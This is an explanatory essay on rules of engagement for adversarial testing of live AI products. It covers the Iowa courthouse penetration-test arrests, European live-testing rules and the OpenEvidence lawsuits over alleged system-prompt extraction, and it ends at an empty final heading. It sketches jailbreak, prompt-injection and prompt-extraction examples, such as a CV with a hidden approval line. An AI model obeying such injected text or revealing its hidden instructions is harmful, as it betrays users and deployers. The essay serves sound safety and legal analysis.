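# Rules of engagement for adversarial testing of deployed AI systems

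## What it means to attack a live AI system in order to test it

Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, means trying to make a system fail or do harm in order to find its weaknesses. Organizations have long hired specialists to break into their own computers, networks or buildings for this purpose, which is known as penetration testing. In the past few years the practice has spread to AI systems, above all to products built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Many of these products are production systems, which real users rely on, rather than separate copies kept for testing. A patient may be asking an assistant about chest pains while a tester is trying to talk the same assistant into giving bad advice. Such tests therefore need rules of engagement, the written terms that set out what testers may do,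 which systems they may target and when, how they must stop, and whom they must tell.

Testers look for flaws, meaning any behavior of an AI system that can cause harm, whether or not a security specialist would call it a vulnerability. A chatbot that gives a diabetic the wrong insulin dose has a flaw even if nobody has hacked it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly includes undesirable behavior and the risk of misuse among the things that AI red teaming should find.

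Ordinary quality testing checks a system against a list of things it ought to do. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) compares this to running existing software tests, and red teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. A quality test of an imaginary symptom checker might put 1,000 written cases to it and find that it sends 960 of the patients to the right place. A red team would look for unusual phrasing that makes it stop recommending an ambulance. One such phrasing proves that the failure exists but gives almost no idea of how many patients will run into it, which is why Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* warns against treating individual examples as a measure of how common a harm is. Well-meaning users can also trigger failures. Microsoft's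 *What is AI red teaming?* includes these failures in the job and adds that testers have to try the same test several times.

A test and a real attack can use identical techniques and may look the same in the system's logs. They differ in permission, purpose and restraint. NIST's glossary describes a *red team* as people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" so that the organization can improve its defenses. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early call to bring this security practice to AI, mentions limits on the attackers to prevent lasting damage. Under NIST's definition of *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, the rules are set before the test starts and authorize the team to carry out defined activities without asking again each time. A tester who goes beyond those activities no longer has that authority and may be in much the same position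 as an intruder.

The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the color to the *Kriegsspiel* that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces it instead to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in American Cold War exercises. The US military was using the term formally by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators probe classified systems, and in the 1990s organizations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. The term became common in AI only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and there it covers attempts to make a model produce hateful,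 false or dangerous answers as well as attempts to break into a system. Its users also disagree about whether a red team needs permission. NIST's definition requires authorization, but *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to outsiders who test released systems with or without the company's explicit consent.

### What a deployed AI product consists of

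At least two organizations are usually behind the text box that a user sees. The model provider makes and serves the AI model, and the deployer builds that model into a product or service. A bank or a clinic is typically a deployer. The product has several layers, and control over them is split.

| Layer | What it does | Who usually controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Produces the text and selects which tool to use | The provider |
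| Hidden instructions (the "system prompt") | Give the model its job and its limits, in ordinary language placed ahead of the user's words | The deployer, sometimes on top of instructions from the provider |
| Safeguards | Training that makes the model decline some requests, and filters that screen what goes in and comes out | The provider for the training and the default filters, the deployer for any it adds |
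| Connected tools and records | Let the model look things up or act: search a file, send an email, book a visit | The deployer, often with the vendors of the connected software |
| Human reviewers | Approve, correct or stop what the model proposes | The deployer's staff or contractors |

No single party can permit an attack on the whole product. A bank, for example, can authorize testers to attack its own instructions and filters, but it cannot waive the model provider's terms of service. A careless test could also expose customer records that the product's tools can access, even though those customers control no part of the product.

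The layers also make it hard to trace a finding to one part of the system. Longpre and colleagues point out that when a closed system declines to answer, outsiders often cannot tell whether a filter blocked the question, the model itself abstained, or the user interface cut the answer off. When a harmful answer gets through, testers likewise have no sure way of knowing which layer is at fault.

Testing the model alone is easier, and Majumdar and colleagues complain that most AI red teaming does just that, neglecting the people and software around it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cybersecurity red teaming. The cybersecurity teams covered more stages of an attack, but none of their papers described exploiting an AI component. Both groups can therefore miss flaws in a live product, since testing one requires knowledge of both models and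 networks.

Connected tools add most to the harm an AI system could do. An agent is an AI system that can take actions through tools, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the concern with agents as shifting from harmful text to harmful action. If an agent answered politely while leaking data through one of its tools, testers would have to check its actions, not only its text, to find the failure.

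### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Suppose a bank's assistant has instructions never to recommend individual shares. If a customer asks for a bedtime story in which an uncle tells his niece which shares to buy, and the assistant writes one that names a real company, the customer has jailbroken the assistant, though without causing much harm.

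Prompt injection is text that a model treats as instructions although it comes from someone with no authority to instruct it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's software hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve the application, and the system does so. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one run of text, with no firm boundary between them. Programmers could prevent older attacks that hid commands in database input by forcing the database to treat that input only as data. David C argues that prompt injection may never have such a fix, and that designers should assume an attacker could do whatever the model's tools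 can do.

People confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, as the software developer Willison (2024) has complained, and the two overlap because injected text can carry a jailbreak. For anyone writing rules, the useful distinction is where the tester has to put the text. A tester can attempt a jailbreak by typing into their own session. To test hidden-text injection, they must plant text in a document, web page or record that the system will read later, perhaps while working for somebody else. Text left in a live system, such as a doctored CV in a recruiting system, keeps working after the test ends.

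### Why anyone tests the production system

Testing a copy of the system would be safer, and is enough for many tests, but a copy can differ from the live system. Its records may be invented and tidier than real ones, its tools may be replaced by stand-ins that return fixed answers, and its filters may have different settings. It also has no staff, so testers cannot use it to find out whether a nurse at the end of a long shift would approve a wrong suggestion.

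Microsoft advises testing applications through the production interface as much as possible, because that is closest to real use, and suggests that teams that began elsewhere do another round there. Article 26 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, requires certain financial firms to undergo advanced penetration tests on live production systems at least every three years.

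Better copies would weaken the case for live testing. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) criticizes earlier simulated environments for agents as static, simplified or few in number. It offers more than 50 of its own, and its developers report strong transfer to real-world scenarios. These environments are an improvement, but even a convincing simulated email program lacks a particular clinic's permissions and habits. Copies also become outdated as providers update models and attackers find new methods.

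Shadow mode is a middle way, in which the agent works on real inputs while its operator blocks all side effects, so it cannot write to outside systems or do anything irreversible. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) places this stage after red teaming and before the agent can affect anyone. Shadow mode removes most of the danger of harmful action, but the privacy problem remains because the agent still reads real people's data. Testers also cannot see what would have happened next, such as whether a pharmacist would have caught a bad order.

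Precautions for testing live systems are older than chatbots. In *Testing Production Systems Safely*, Türpe and Eichler (2009) drew on their own work as penetration testers to recommend careful choice of test cases and techniques, partial isolation of subsystems, and organizational measures. These precautions also apply to AI systems. But a language model can produce different outputs from the same input, so testers repeat their attempts, and each attempt to make a live agent send a wrong prescription is another chance that it will send one. The defensible course is probably to learn as much as possible from tests on a copy and in shadow mode, and to attack the live system only to answer questions that can't be answered any other way.

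### Who does the testing

Employees of the provider or the deployer test with their employer's permission and can often see the system's internals. They are also well placed to get a flaw fixed. But Gillespie and colleagues observe that employees may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request, and that confidentiality agreements may stop them from raising concerns in public. The rules for employees are mostly internal policy, although a deployer's employee is still an outsider to the provider.

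Invited outsiders range from experts to untrained crowdworkers. OpenAI enlisted more than 50 experts to test its GPT-4 model before release in 2023, Anthropic once told several hundred untrained crowdworkers to make its chatbot misbehave, and over 2,000 volunteers attacked leading models at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference. An agreement gives these testers permission, and it protects them only for actions that its wording covers and the signer has the power to authorize. The most developed form of such an agreement is the penetration-testing contract. The system's owner also chooses whom to invite, which Longpre and colleagues see as a conflict of interest. They report a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at a company helps them get invited.

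Uninvited outsiders are academics, security firms or curious customers who test without specific permission. Their findings include many jailbreaks and safeguards that failed in less widely spoken languages. Some companies publish a general policy on what outsiders may test and how to report it. Where there is no such policy, testers risk a suspended account or a lawsuit. Proposals for a safe harbor, meaning a promise or law that shields good-faith researchers who keep to stated conditions, are mainly for these outsiders. Good-faith research is testing done to find and fix flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm. Even a well-meaning researcher has a weak claim to good faith after downloading a thousand real patient files to prove a point.

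### Four questions for any set of rules

1. Who authorizes the test? Authorization is permission from someone with the legal power to give it. For an AI product that can take several signatures, because the provider, the deployer and a software vendor may each control a part. An uninvited tester has no signature at all and must rely on a published policy or on the law.

2. What is in scope? The scope is the set of systems, accounts, data and actions that a test may and may not touch. A list of machines is not enough for an agent, since one permitted chat window may open onto a dozen tools. For high-risk systems, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends writing down what the imagined attacker can do, which tools are available, whether testers may deceive staff and what counts as success.

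3. What limits the harm? Testers can use dummy accounts and invented patients, cap the number of attempts and keep someone at hand who can undo an action. They also need a stop condition, an event agreed in advance that ends the test at once, such as the first appearance of a real person's record.

4. Who hears of the findings, and when? The usual answer is coordinated disclosure: the tester reports the flaw privately first, and the parties agree when to publish, so that the owner can fix it. Prompt injection strains this arrangement. If David C is right that no complete fix may ever come, an agreement to wait for one could keep a finding secret indefinitely, and a fixed date is safer. There is also the matter of how far the news should travel. A flaw in a model can affect every product built on it, so a tester who tells only one deployer may leave all the others exposed.

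## The penetration-testing contract and the arrests at an Iowa courthouse

A penetration-testing contract is meant to settle questions of permission, scope, harm and disclosure before testing begins. Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn were working under such a contract in September 2019 when sheriff's deputies arrested them at a courthouse in Iowa. Their client had listed the courthouse as a target, but the county sheriff objected that the building did not belong to the client.

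### What the contract allowed

The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired Coalfire to test how well it protected sensitive court data. Coalfire, the Colorado security firm that employed both men, had done similar work for the courts in 2015. The Associated Press (2019) reported in September that the new contract was worth $75,000 and that the court administration's head of information technology had signed it on May 28. The contract covered buildings as well as computers. Coalfire planned to "attempt to collect physical documentation" at the Judicial Branch Building and the Polk County Courthouse, both in Des Moines, and at the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel.

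The testers could impersonate staff and contractors, talk their way in under false pretenses, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020). They could not subvert alarms, force doors open or enter areas that require protective equipment. The rules of engagement also listed lockpicking as a permitted method, according to DeMercurio and Wynn (2026), in *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment*, a filing from their later civil suit. Nobody seems to have decided beforehand whether slipping a latch with a piece of plastic counted as picking a lock or forcing a door.

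The rules were also unclear about the hours for testing. One section set testing between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. Mountain Time, although Iowa is on Central Time, and another allowed physical tests "during the day and evening", according to an Ars Technica article that the filing quotes. The filing itself gives 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. as the window for physical attacks. The two testers maintain in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that the client specifically asked for covert entry after hours. Court officials told state lawmakers that they had not expected physical tests outside business hours.

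The client did not want local police to know about the test in advance, because it would partly measure their response. The testers instead carried a letter of authorization, which people in the trade call a "get out of jail free" letter. Three court employees had signed it, and it listed contacts who could confirm by phone that the test was authorized.

### The arrests

The tests at the first buildings went smoothly. A state trooper came across the pair in the Judicial Branch Building, checked their authorization and let them continue. Their contact there emailed to congratulate them after finding their business card on his desk.

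The testers reached the Dallas County Courthouse late on September 10 and found a door unlocked. They shut it, let it lock, then slid a plastic cutting board through the crack and worked the latch. The alarm went off, and they stayed inside to wait for the police. The account of what happened next comes from one side's court filing, but much of it relies on time-stamped police video.

The first officer arrived at about 12:31 a.m. Ten minutes later the testers came downstairs with their hands raised and handed over their driver's licenses and the letter. A sergeant phoned Andrew Shirley, one of the signatories, who said he thought the letter covered the situation. At 12:54 a deputy told the two men they could leave. They stayed to answer questions, and one deputy said he wanted a job like that. Sheriff Chad Leonard pulled up at 12:56. He told the testers that the courthouse was county property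 and, within 45 seconds of reaching the steps, asked an officer to take them in.

KrebsOnSecurity, quoting Ars Technica, gives a messier account of the phone calls, in which one contact on the letter did not answer and another said he didn't believe the men had permission for physical intrusions. Leonard also thought the men had broken their own rules by forcing a door and trying to turn off the alarm. Coalfire vehemently denied that they had tried to turn off the alarm. Years later, when the testers' lawyer questioned him, Leonard gave another reason, that he had not believed Shirley really worked for the state. According to the filing, he never raised this doubt on any of the videos, where he complained about whose building it was.

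### Who could give permission

Iowa's counties own and protect their courthouses and provide space in them for the state-run courts (Associated Press, 2019). Leonard said that he controlled the courthouse and that nobody else could authorize such a test, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). State senator Amy Sinclair similarly argued that the judicial branch could not authorize a break-in at facilities it neither owned nor guarded.

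The testers' lawyers had a decent reply. Leonard conceded under oath that the courts were a "rent-free tenant" of the building. A judge chaired its security committee, and in 2008 a judge had signed a security order that the sheriff had to carry out. In 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court banned weapons from the courtrooms and public areas of every courthouse in the state, citing its constitutional power to supervise the courts. These facts make it hard to treat security as the county's responsibility alone, but it isn't obvious that the power to ban weapons also allows the courts to authorize outsiders to enter at midnight.

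The judicial branch hired the law firm Faegre Baker Daniels to investigate. According to an October report by the Associated Press (2019), the firm concluded that the state seemed to have authority over security in the areas it oversees, but that it was unclear whether this extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. The testers were therefore in an area where the state's authority was disputed as soon as they opened the outside door. The firm found no deception by Coalfire or the court administrators. It blamed ambiguous contract language, poor supervision and, above all, a failure to consider the counties.

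The state at first said it had hired Coalfire to test only electronic access to court records, not to force entry into a building. It then released a contract that described physical penetration tests, and the court administration and Coalfire issued nearly identical statements about their "different interpretations" of its scope.

### The charges and the civil suit

The two men spent about 20 hours in jail, accused of third-degree burglary, a felony, and possession of burglar's tools. A magistrate raised their bonds from $5,000 to $50,000 each. She later swore that nobody had told her who had hired them, and that she would have considered releasing them without bond if she had known. The charges were reduced to trespass in late October. In *After Clear Exoneration, Ruling Remains Questionable in Iowa State Courts Incident* (2019), Coalfire protested that its employees had only done the job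 they were there to do. Prosecutors dropped the case on January 30, 2020, but Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that he knew of no way to remove the charges from the federal database.

DeMercurio and Wynn sued Dallas County and Leonard. The suit ended on January 21, 2026, with an agreement to pay them $600,000 and no confidentiality clause, their lawyer announced (Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*). The settlement came without a verdict on whether the state could permit the entry, so it cannot confirm that the testers' work was authorized, although they take it that way. Diaz called the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the judicial branch, and complained that the legislature had made the branch immune from suit.

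The Iowa Supreme Court had changed its rules long before that, in October 2019, when it barred testers from physically breaking in or entering after hours. It also required a lawyer to review every testing contract and the court administrator to approve each one personally, with input from sheriffs and others. The legal review and the consultation with sheriffs address what went wrong in Adel. The ban on after-hours entry is harder to defend, because burglars can break in at night and the courts can no longer test their buildings' security then.

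### What each clause is for

The Iowa documents were of a well-established kind. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115) calls for a written plan that covers scope, who may test, logistics, sensitive data and what to do in an incident. Its appendices include a template for rules of engagement, according to a NIST bulletin (2008). FedRAMP, the US program that vets cloud services for government use, has published its own guidance, with sections on scoping, rules of engagement and the report.

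The signatory clause is meant to keep testers from relying on permission from somebody who can't give it, and mistakes over this clause did more damage in Iowa than those over any other. NIST advises that when part of an organization's network sits on a third party's, the other owner usually has to consent in writing as well, and it gives similar advice for systems shared by several organizations. It also makes outside testers responsible for ensuring that they have proper authority. If Coalfire had applied this advice to buildings, it would have sought a second signature from Dallas County. McAndrew admitted that the company had not understood what the state owned and what the county owned. Chris Nickerson, who runs another testing firm, blamed poor planning and contract management for endangering the testers.

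A target list keeps testers from attacking the wrong thing. For computers, it gives the number of systems and their network addresses. Iowa's list led the testers to the right courthouse. "This is the address they gave us," DeMercurio told the sheriff. But a correct address does not establish who may authorize a break-in there.

Exclusions protect anything too important or fragile to risk. NIST's example is a payroll database, which the plan should name so that nobody attacks it by mistake. Excluding the county's part of the courthouse would at least have raised the question of who could authorize the test, but the exclusion would have been hard to follow because testers could hardly reach a judge's chambers without crossing county hallways.

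The time window keeps tests away from times when an outage would do the most harm, and it helps staff tell testers from intruders. This clause failed in Iowa. Deputies met the pair at about 12:41 a.m., or 11:41 p.m. Mountain Time. That is outside a window of 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., inside one of 6 p.m. to 6 a.m., and arguable if the limit is "evening".

Lists of forbidden techniques prevent damage and keep testers from doing things the client never imagined. NIST wants the approach and tools described in detail, including how testers will obtain any passwords they plan to crack. Iowa's ban on forcing doors was less detailed. Leonard read it as covering any tool that opened a locked door, even though the rules allowed lockpicking and he had heard of no damage.

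Testers have to protect the evidence they collect, in storage and in transit, and delete it afterwards, so that the test doesn't become a data breach. They also have to remove any tools they installed on the client's machines. Investigators found a small electronic device with Coalfire's logo in the Polk County Courthouse, though nobody accused the company's team of mishandling court papers.

NIST suggests a memo of one or two pages that testers can show to people they meet, listing the permitted and forbidden activities and a contact who can vouch for them. The contact is there to keep a misunderstanding from escalating. In Adel, the testers' letter satisfied the deputies but not the sheriff. Its three contacts, all at the state courts, could confirm only that the state had hired the testers, and he did not accept that as sufficient. A contact in the sheriff's own office would have been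 more useful.

The stop procedure limits the damage once something goes wrong. The testers said in a joint statement that they continued testing after the alarm sounded, so the alarm was evidently not a stop condition. That was reasonable if the purpose was to measure the response, but it meant that officers who knew nothing of the test approached a dark building to confront two strangers. Senators complained that the test had put officers and testers in danger. McAndrew said afterwards that Coalfire would probably insist on telling law enforcement before testing public bodies again.

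Finally, the report keeps findings from getting lost or reaching the client in a form nobody can check. FedRAMP's outline includes the scope, a timeline, the tests performed, the evidence, and the access paths, or the routes testers used to get in. DeMercurio and Wynn say they delivered a thorough report with practical fixes, which the state ignored while it dealt with the political controversy.

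### Live tests of European financial firms

Warning the police protects testers but spoils a test of how the police respond. European financial regulators have dealt with the same conflict by telling only a few people about each test. Their method is threat-led penetration testing, in which testers study which real attackers are likely to target a firm and then imitate them against its live systems. The European Central Bank and national central banks set out this method in 2018 in the TIBER-EU framework. In 2025 the European Commission adopted technical standards detailing the procedure for the tests that the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) now requires.

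A small control team inside the firm runs the test without telling the staff who defend the firm's systems. The team has to be senior enough to get decisions made quickly. It can recognize when the defenders have mistaken the test for a real attack and step in before they shut down a service or call the police. A supervising authority follows the test and approves its scope. The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks, which makes secrecy valuable but hard to keep.

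Before the attack starts, the control team assesses what could go wrong on live systems, such as corrupted data, damaged equipment or interrupted payments, and it must manage those risks throughout the test. The head of the team can suspend the test in exceptional circumstances when continuing would endanger data, assets or critical services. That person knows about the test from the start, so nobody has to work out while it is under way whether the intruders are genuine.

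DORA includes specific rules for outside suppliers, because a bank's critical systems often run on their computers. If a supplier is in scope, the bank must secure its participation and remains responsible for the test. Contracts with suppliers of critical services must also oblige them to cooperate, so that the bank does not have to seek their consent shortly before a test. Where a test might harm a supplier's other customers, the supplier can instead hire an outside tester for a pooled test covering several financial firms.

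A control team in Iowa could have included one senior person from the sheriff's office, sworn to secrecy, while the deputies on patrol knew nothing. The test would have stayed realistic, and the county would have had the chance to agree or refuse before September. The full European procedure takes months and needs a regulator's attention, which is too much for most organizations. Its main precautions are much easier to adopt: a few informed people, a written list of what could go wrong, consent from suppliers, and one person who can halt the test.

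### What the contract takes for granted

Even a careful version of this contract relies on the parties being able to list the targets, such as a server or a courthouse at a known address. An AI product is harder to specify because what it can reach depends on its tools and on the text it reads. It can also change after the parties sign. If the model provider releases an update on the second day of a test, the testers will be attacking a different system, even though its name on the target list is the same.

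The contract also works best when the target has one owner. In Iowa, the testers were jailed because two public bodies shared a building. Control of an AI product is usually split among more parties, and the model provider may serve thousands of other customers from the same computers. DORA can make a bank's suppliers cooperate, but a small clinic has no such law behind it and little bargaining power to get a large AI company to sign.

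A penetration-testing contract also assumes that behavior is repeatable. A latch that gives way to a plastic card tonight will probably give way tomorrow, so the client can repeat the attack, repair the latch and check the repair. A chatbot, however, might give a dangerous answer to a certain question only 2% of the time. If the attempts are independent, a retest of 20 tries will find no failure about two times in three, even if nobody has fixed anything. It takes 149 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A contract for testing such a system has to specify how many attempts without a failure count as a pass.

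The contract also rests on the assumption that the client can repair the fault. Dallas County could replace a latch in an afternoon, but a deployer cannot retrain a provider's model, and if David C is right, nobody can fully fix prompt injection. The remedy may then be to remove a tool from the system or require a person to approve its actions, and the contract should name someone with the authority to order either.

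## Whether a hostile prompt is a computer crime: the OpenEvidence lawsuits

A tester without a contract must rely on the general law against hacking. Legislators wrote most of that law when breaking into a computer meant guessing a password or exploiting a programming error, whereas a chatbot accepts any text from anyone. In 2025 OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company whose chatbot answers doctors' medical questions, sued three competitors for allegedly trying to make the chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. Although the defendants were not safety researchers, their alleged prompts closely resemble those a red team would use.

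### What US and British law forbid

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It primarily prohibits intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or exceeding authorized access, and thereby obtaining information from a protected computer, which in practice means almost any machine on the internet. People act without authorization if they have no right to be in the system at all, and exceed authorized access if they may enter the system but obtain information in it that they are not entitled to. A separate provision covers intentionally damaging a computer by sending code or commands.

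Prosecutors can bring charges under the act, and victims can sue. A criminal charge of obtaining information requires no loss. To sue, a plaintiff usually has to show at least $5,000 of loss within one year, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. A company reaches that amount if its engineers spend 50 hours reading logs at $100 an hour. The act also lets a victim sue without that loss if the conduct impaired, or could have impaired, somebody's medical diagnosis, treatment or care. For anyone testing a medical chatbot, that clause is probably a bigger concern than the $5,000 threshold.

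The Supreme Court narrowed the act in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a police database. He had a valid login, though his department forbade personal use. The Court held 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorized access. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, a person breaks this part of the law by obtaining information from off-limits areas, such as restricted files, folders or databases, but not by accessing permitted information for an improper purpose. The Court compared these limits to gates that are either up or down. In a footnote, it left open whether a contract or policy can count as a gate or only a technical barrier can.

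Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is in some ways stricter. Under section 1, a person commits an offense by making a computer perform any function with intent to get access to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorized. The attempt doesn't have to succeed, and nobody has to lose money. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Section 2 raises it to five years if the person intends to commit a further crime. Section 3 allows up to ten years for an unauthorized act if the person intends to impair a computer or is reckless about whether the act will impair one. Section 3ZA, added later, covers unauthorized acts that cause or risk serious damage, with a maximum of life imprisonment where the damage is death, illness or injury.

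### What OpenEvidence alleged

OpenEvidence let the public ask two questions a week and gave healthcare professionals unlimited use of a stronger model. To register, a professional entered a National Provider Identifier (NPI), the ten-digit number the US government assigns to healthcare providers.

OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, a Montreal firm with a competing chatbot, in February 2025. Its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleges that Louis Mullie, Pathway's co-founder and chief medical officer, registered in September 2024 with the National Provider Identifier (NPI) of a real clinician in Florida. Around November 9, he allegedly entered dozens of prompts asking for the hidden instructions of OpenEvidence's chatbot, many disguised as medical questions, and typed a taunt. OpenEvidence sent a cease-and-desist letter on December 19. It alleged that Pathway accessed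 the platform again while engineers were still blocking the accounts.

OpenEvidence called all this prompt injection, but Mullie was typing into his own session, so "attempted jailbreaking" would be more accurate. The legal difference could be large, because a tester who plants text in somebody else's records has altered data as well as requested it.

The other two suits followed in June 2025. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection to Steal AI Trade Secrets* reports that the second complaint, filed on June 20, alleged that engineers at Doximity, an online platform for doctors, posed as doctors to manipulate the chatbot. The third suit accused Veracity Health of breaking the terms of service to access the product and obtain information from it.

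### How Pathway answered

Pathway asked the court in June 2025 to dismiss the case against it. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) described a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope. Pathway's lawyers stressed that Mullie, a licensed doctor in Canada, had used his real name and email address, and that Canadian doctors don't have NPIs. They also accused OpenEvidence's technical lead of posing as a physician to open a Pathway account.

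At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. Both sides were therefore arguing about what the law covers, and the allegations had not been proven.

| Claim | What OpenEvidence alleged | What Pathway Medical answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trade secrets | Pathway took, or threatened to take, hidden instructions that only a few employees could see | OpenEvidence never identified the secret and described only attempts to get it |
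| CFAA | Pathway got in with false credentials, tried to extract restricted information and caused at least $5,000 of damage | The website was public, Pathway obtained no "computer information", and no system suffered damage |
| Breach of contract | The terms of use banned impersonation and getting around protective measures | The terms were not an enforceable contract, and OpenEvidence suffered no harm |
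| Copyright law's ban on circumvention | Pathway bypassed technical protections on copyrighted software | Mullie used a standard account and ordinary text, and bypassed nothing |

A fifth claim, for unfair competition under Massachusetts law, relied on the same events.

Pathway had a good answer to the trade-secrets claim. OpenEvidence called its instructions a "crown jewel" but never showed them to the court, even under seal. It alleged only "on information and belief" that Pathway had obtained or used them, the phrase lawyers use for what they suspect but can't yet show. Pathway also pointed out that Anthropic publishes its system prompts, so hidden instructions are not inherently secret. But Pathway went too far in treating an unsuccessful attempt as wholly outside the law, because federal law also lets a judge forbid threatened misappropriation, though a company would still need some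 evidence of the threat.

### Whether a chat box has a gate

Pathway based its main CFAA argument on hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn (2022). In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that collecting data from public web pages is not access without authorization, because those pages have no access restriction to bypass. Pathway argued that the same rule covered OpenEvidence's chat, since anyone could ask it a question without logging in.

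This argument works for the chat box but less well for the hidden instructions behind it. Those instructions were never on a public page, and OpenEvidence maintained that it had trained the model not to reveal them. If they are an off-limits area in the sense of Van Buren, a user could exceed authorized access by extracting them, even though the chat box is open to everyone.

A model's refusal probably cannot count as a gate. A restricted folder stays closed to anyone without the right permission, but a refusal is just one possible output, and rewording the prompt may produce a different one. According to the complaint itself, the user's text and the hidden instructions reach the model together as a single command. The user types a request into a product built to respond to requests and does not enter a place where the instructions are kept.

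The problem with this argument is that it also applies to a person who enters a database command in a shop's search box and gets back the customer list. That person has only typed into an open box too, and intruders have broken into computers this way for decades. The two cases probably differ in what the owner has invited. A shop invites visitors to enter search terms, not to run commands on its database. The owner of a chatbot invites instructions in ordinary language, and OpenEvidence accepted that such a system has to respond to whatever a user enters.

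On that view, asking a chatbot for its instructions looks more like asking a rude question than breaking in. The legal answer should change once the chatbot can reach other people's data. OpenEvidence gave the example of an order-tracking bot that a user manipulates into handing over another customer's account data. That data is meant for the account holder, and anyone who gets it through the bot has bypassed the login that protects it. The same would hold for a hospital assistant that can open patient files. A tester takes a modest legal risk by asking the assistant to recite its instructions, but a serious one by making it fetch a stranger's lab results.

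Pathway's argument that it obtained no "computer information" is weaker than it looks, because the act refers only to "information" and doesn't require it to be secret or valuable. If Mullie had no right to use the professional version at all, the ordinary medical answers he received there might count as information under the act. The act also makes attempts a crime, so failure would help a defendant mainly in a civil suit, where the plaintiff has to show some loss.

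### False identities and terms of use

The alleged use of another clinician's NPI is the part of the complaint that should most worry a careful tester. The decision in hiQ concerned pages that anyone could open, while Mullie allegedly used a false number to get an account reserved for professionals. The NPI requirement seems to be a gate, but a weak one, because the US government publishes NPIs in a searchable directory. Entering one is therefore more like stating who you are than like entering a password. Pathway Medical also argued that Mullie could have typed the same text without an account.

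A court could go either way on this. The false number allegedly got Mullie unlimited questions and a better model, which have some value, but it didn't get him any closer to the hidden instructions. The court would find access without authorization if it saw the NPI check as a login, but would leave the matter to contract law if it saw the check as a form that people fill in dishonestly. Using a real clinician's number is worse than making one up, because it involves a third person and might violate identity-fraud laws.

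Breaking a website's terms of use is a poor basis for a hacking charge. Pathway Medical quoted Facebook v. Power Ventures, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision, for the rule that such a breach, "without more", doesn't violate the CFAA. Otherwise, lying about your age on a dating site would be a crime. But the court ruled against Power, the company Facebook had sued, because it kept accessing Facebook after being told in writing to stop. OpenEvidence's strongest fact under that precedent was therefore the alleged access after its December letter, though this was only one visit.

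Massachusetts is also outside the Ninth Circuit. The First Circuit, which covers it, remarked in 2003 that an explicit statement on a website could be enough to make access unauthorized. Van Buren has made that remark look dated, but the Supreme Court's footnote did not overrule it, so the law is somewhat less certain for a tester in Boston than for one in San Francisco.

Breaking the terms can still be expensive. After hiQ won its appeal on the CFAA, the trial court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. Ropes & Gray reports that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Pathway tried to avoid a similar outcome by arguing that OpenEvidence never asked visitors to accept its terms. That defense is reasonable for someone who typed a question on the public page but less convincing for Mullie, who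 had registered.

The two sides also disagreed about loss. OpenEvidence counted what it had spent on investigating and on blocking accounts, which it put at well over $5,000. Pathway Medical replied that the act covers technological harm, such as crashed systems or corrupted files, and quoted Van Buren in support. The act's definition of loss does include the cost of responding to an offense, so OpenEvidence's spending may have counted if there was an offense to respond to. That spending wouldn't prove the separate claim that Pathway had damaged a computer, and the complaint doesn't describe any system that ran worse after the chat.

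### How the three suits ended

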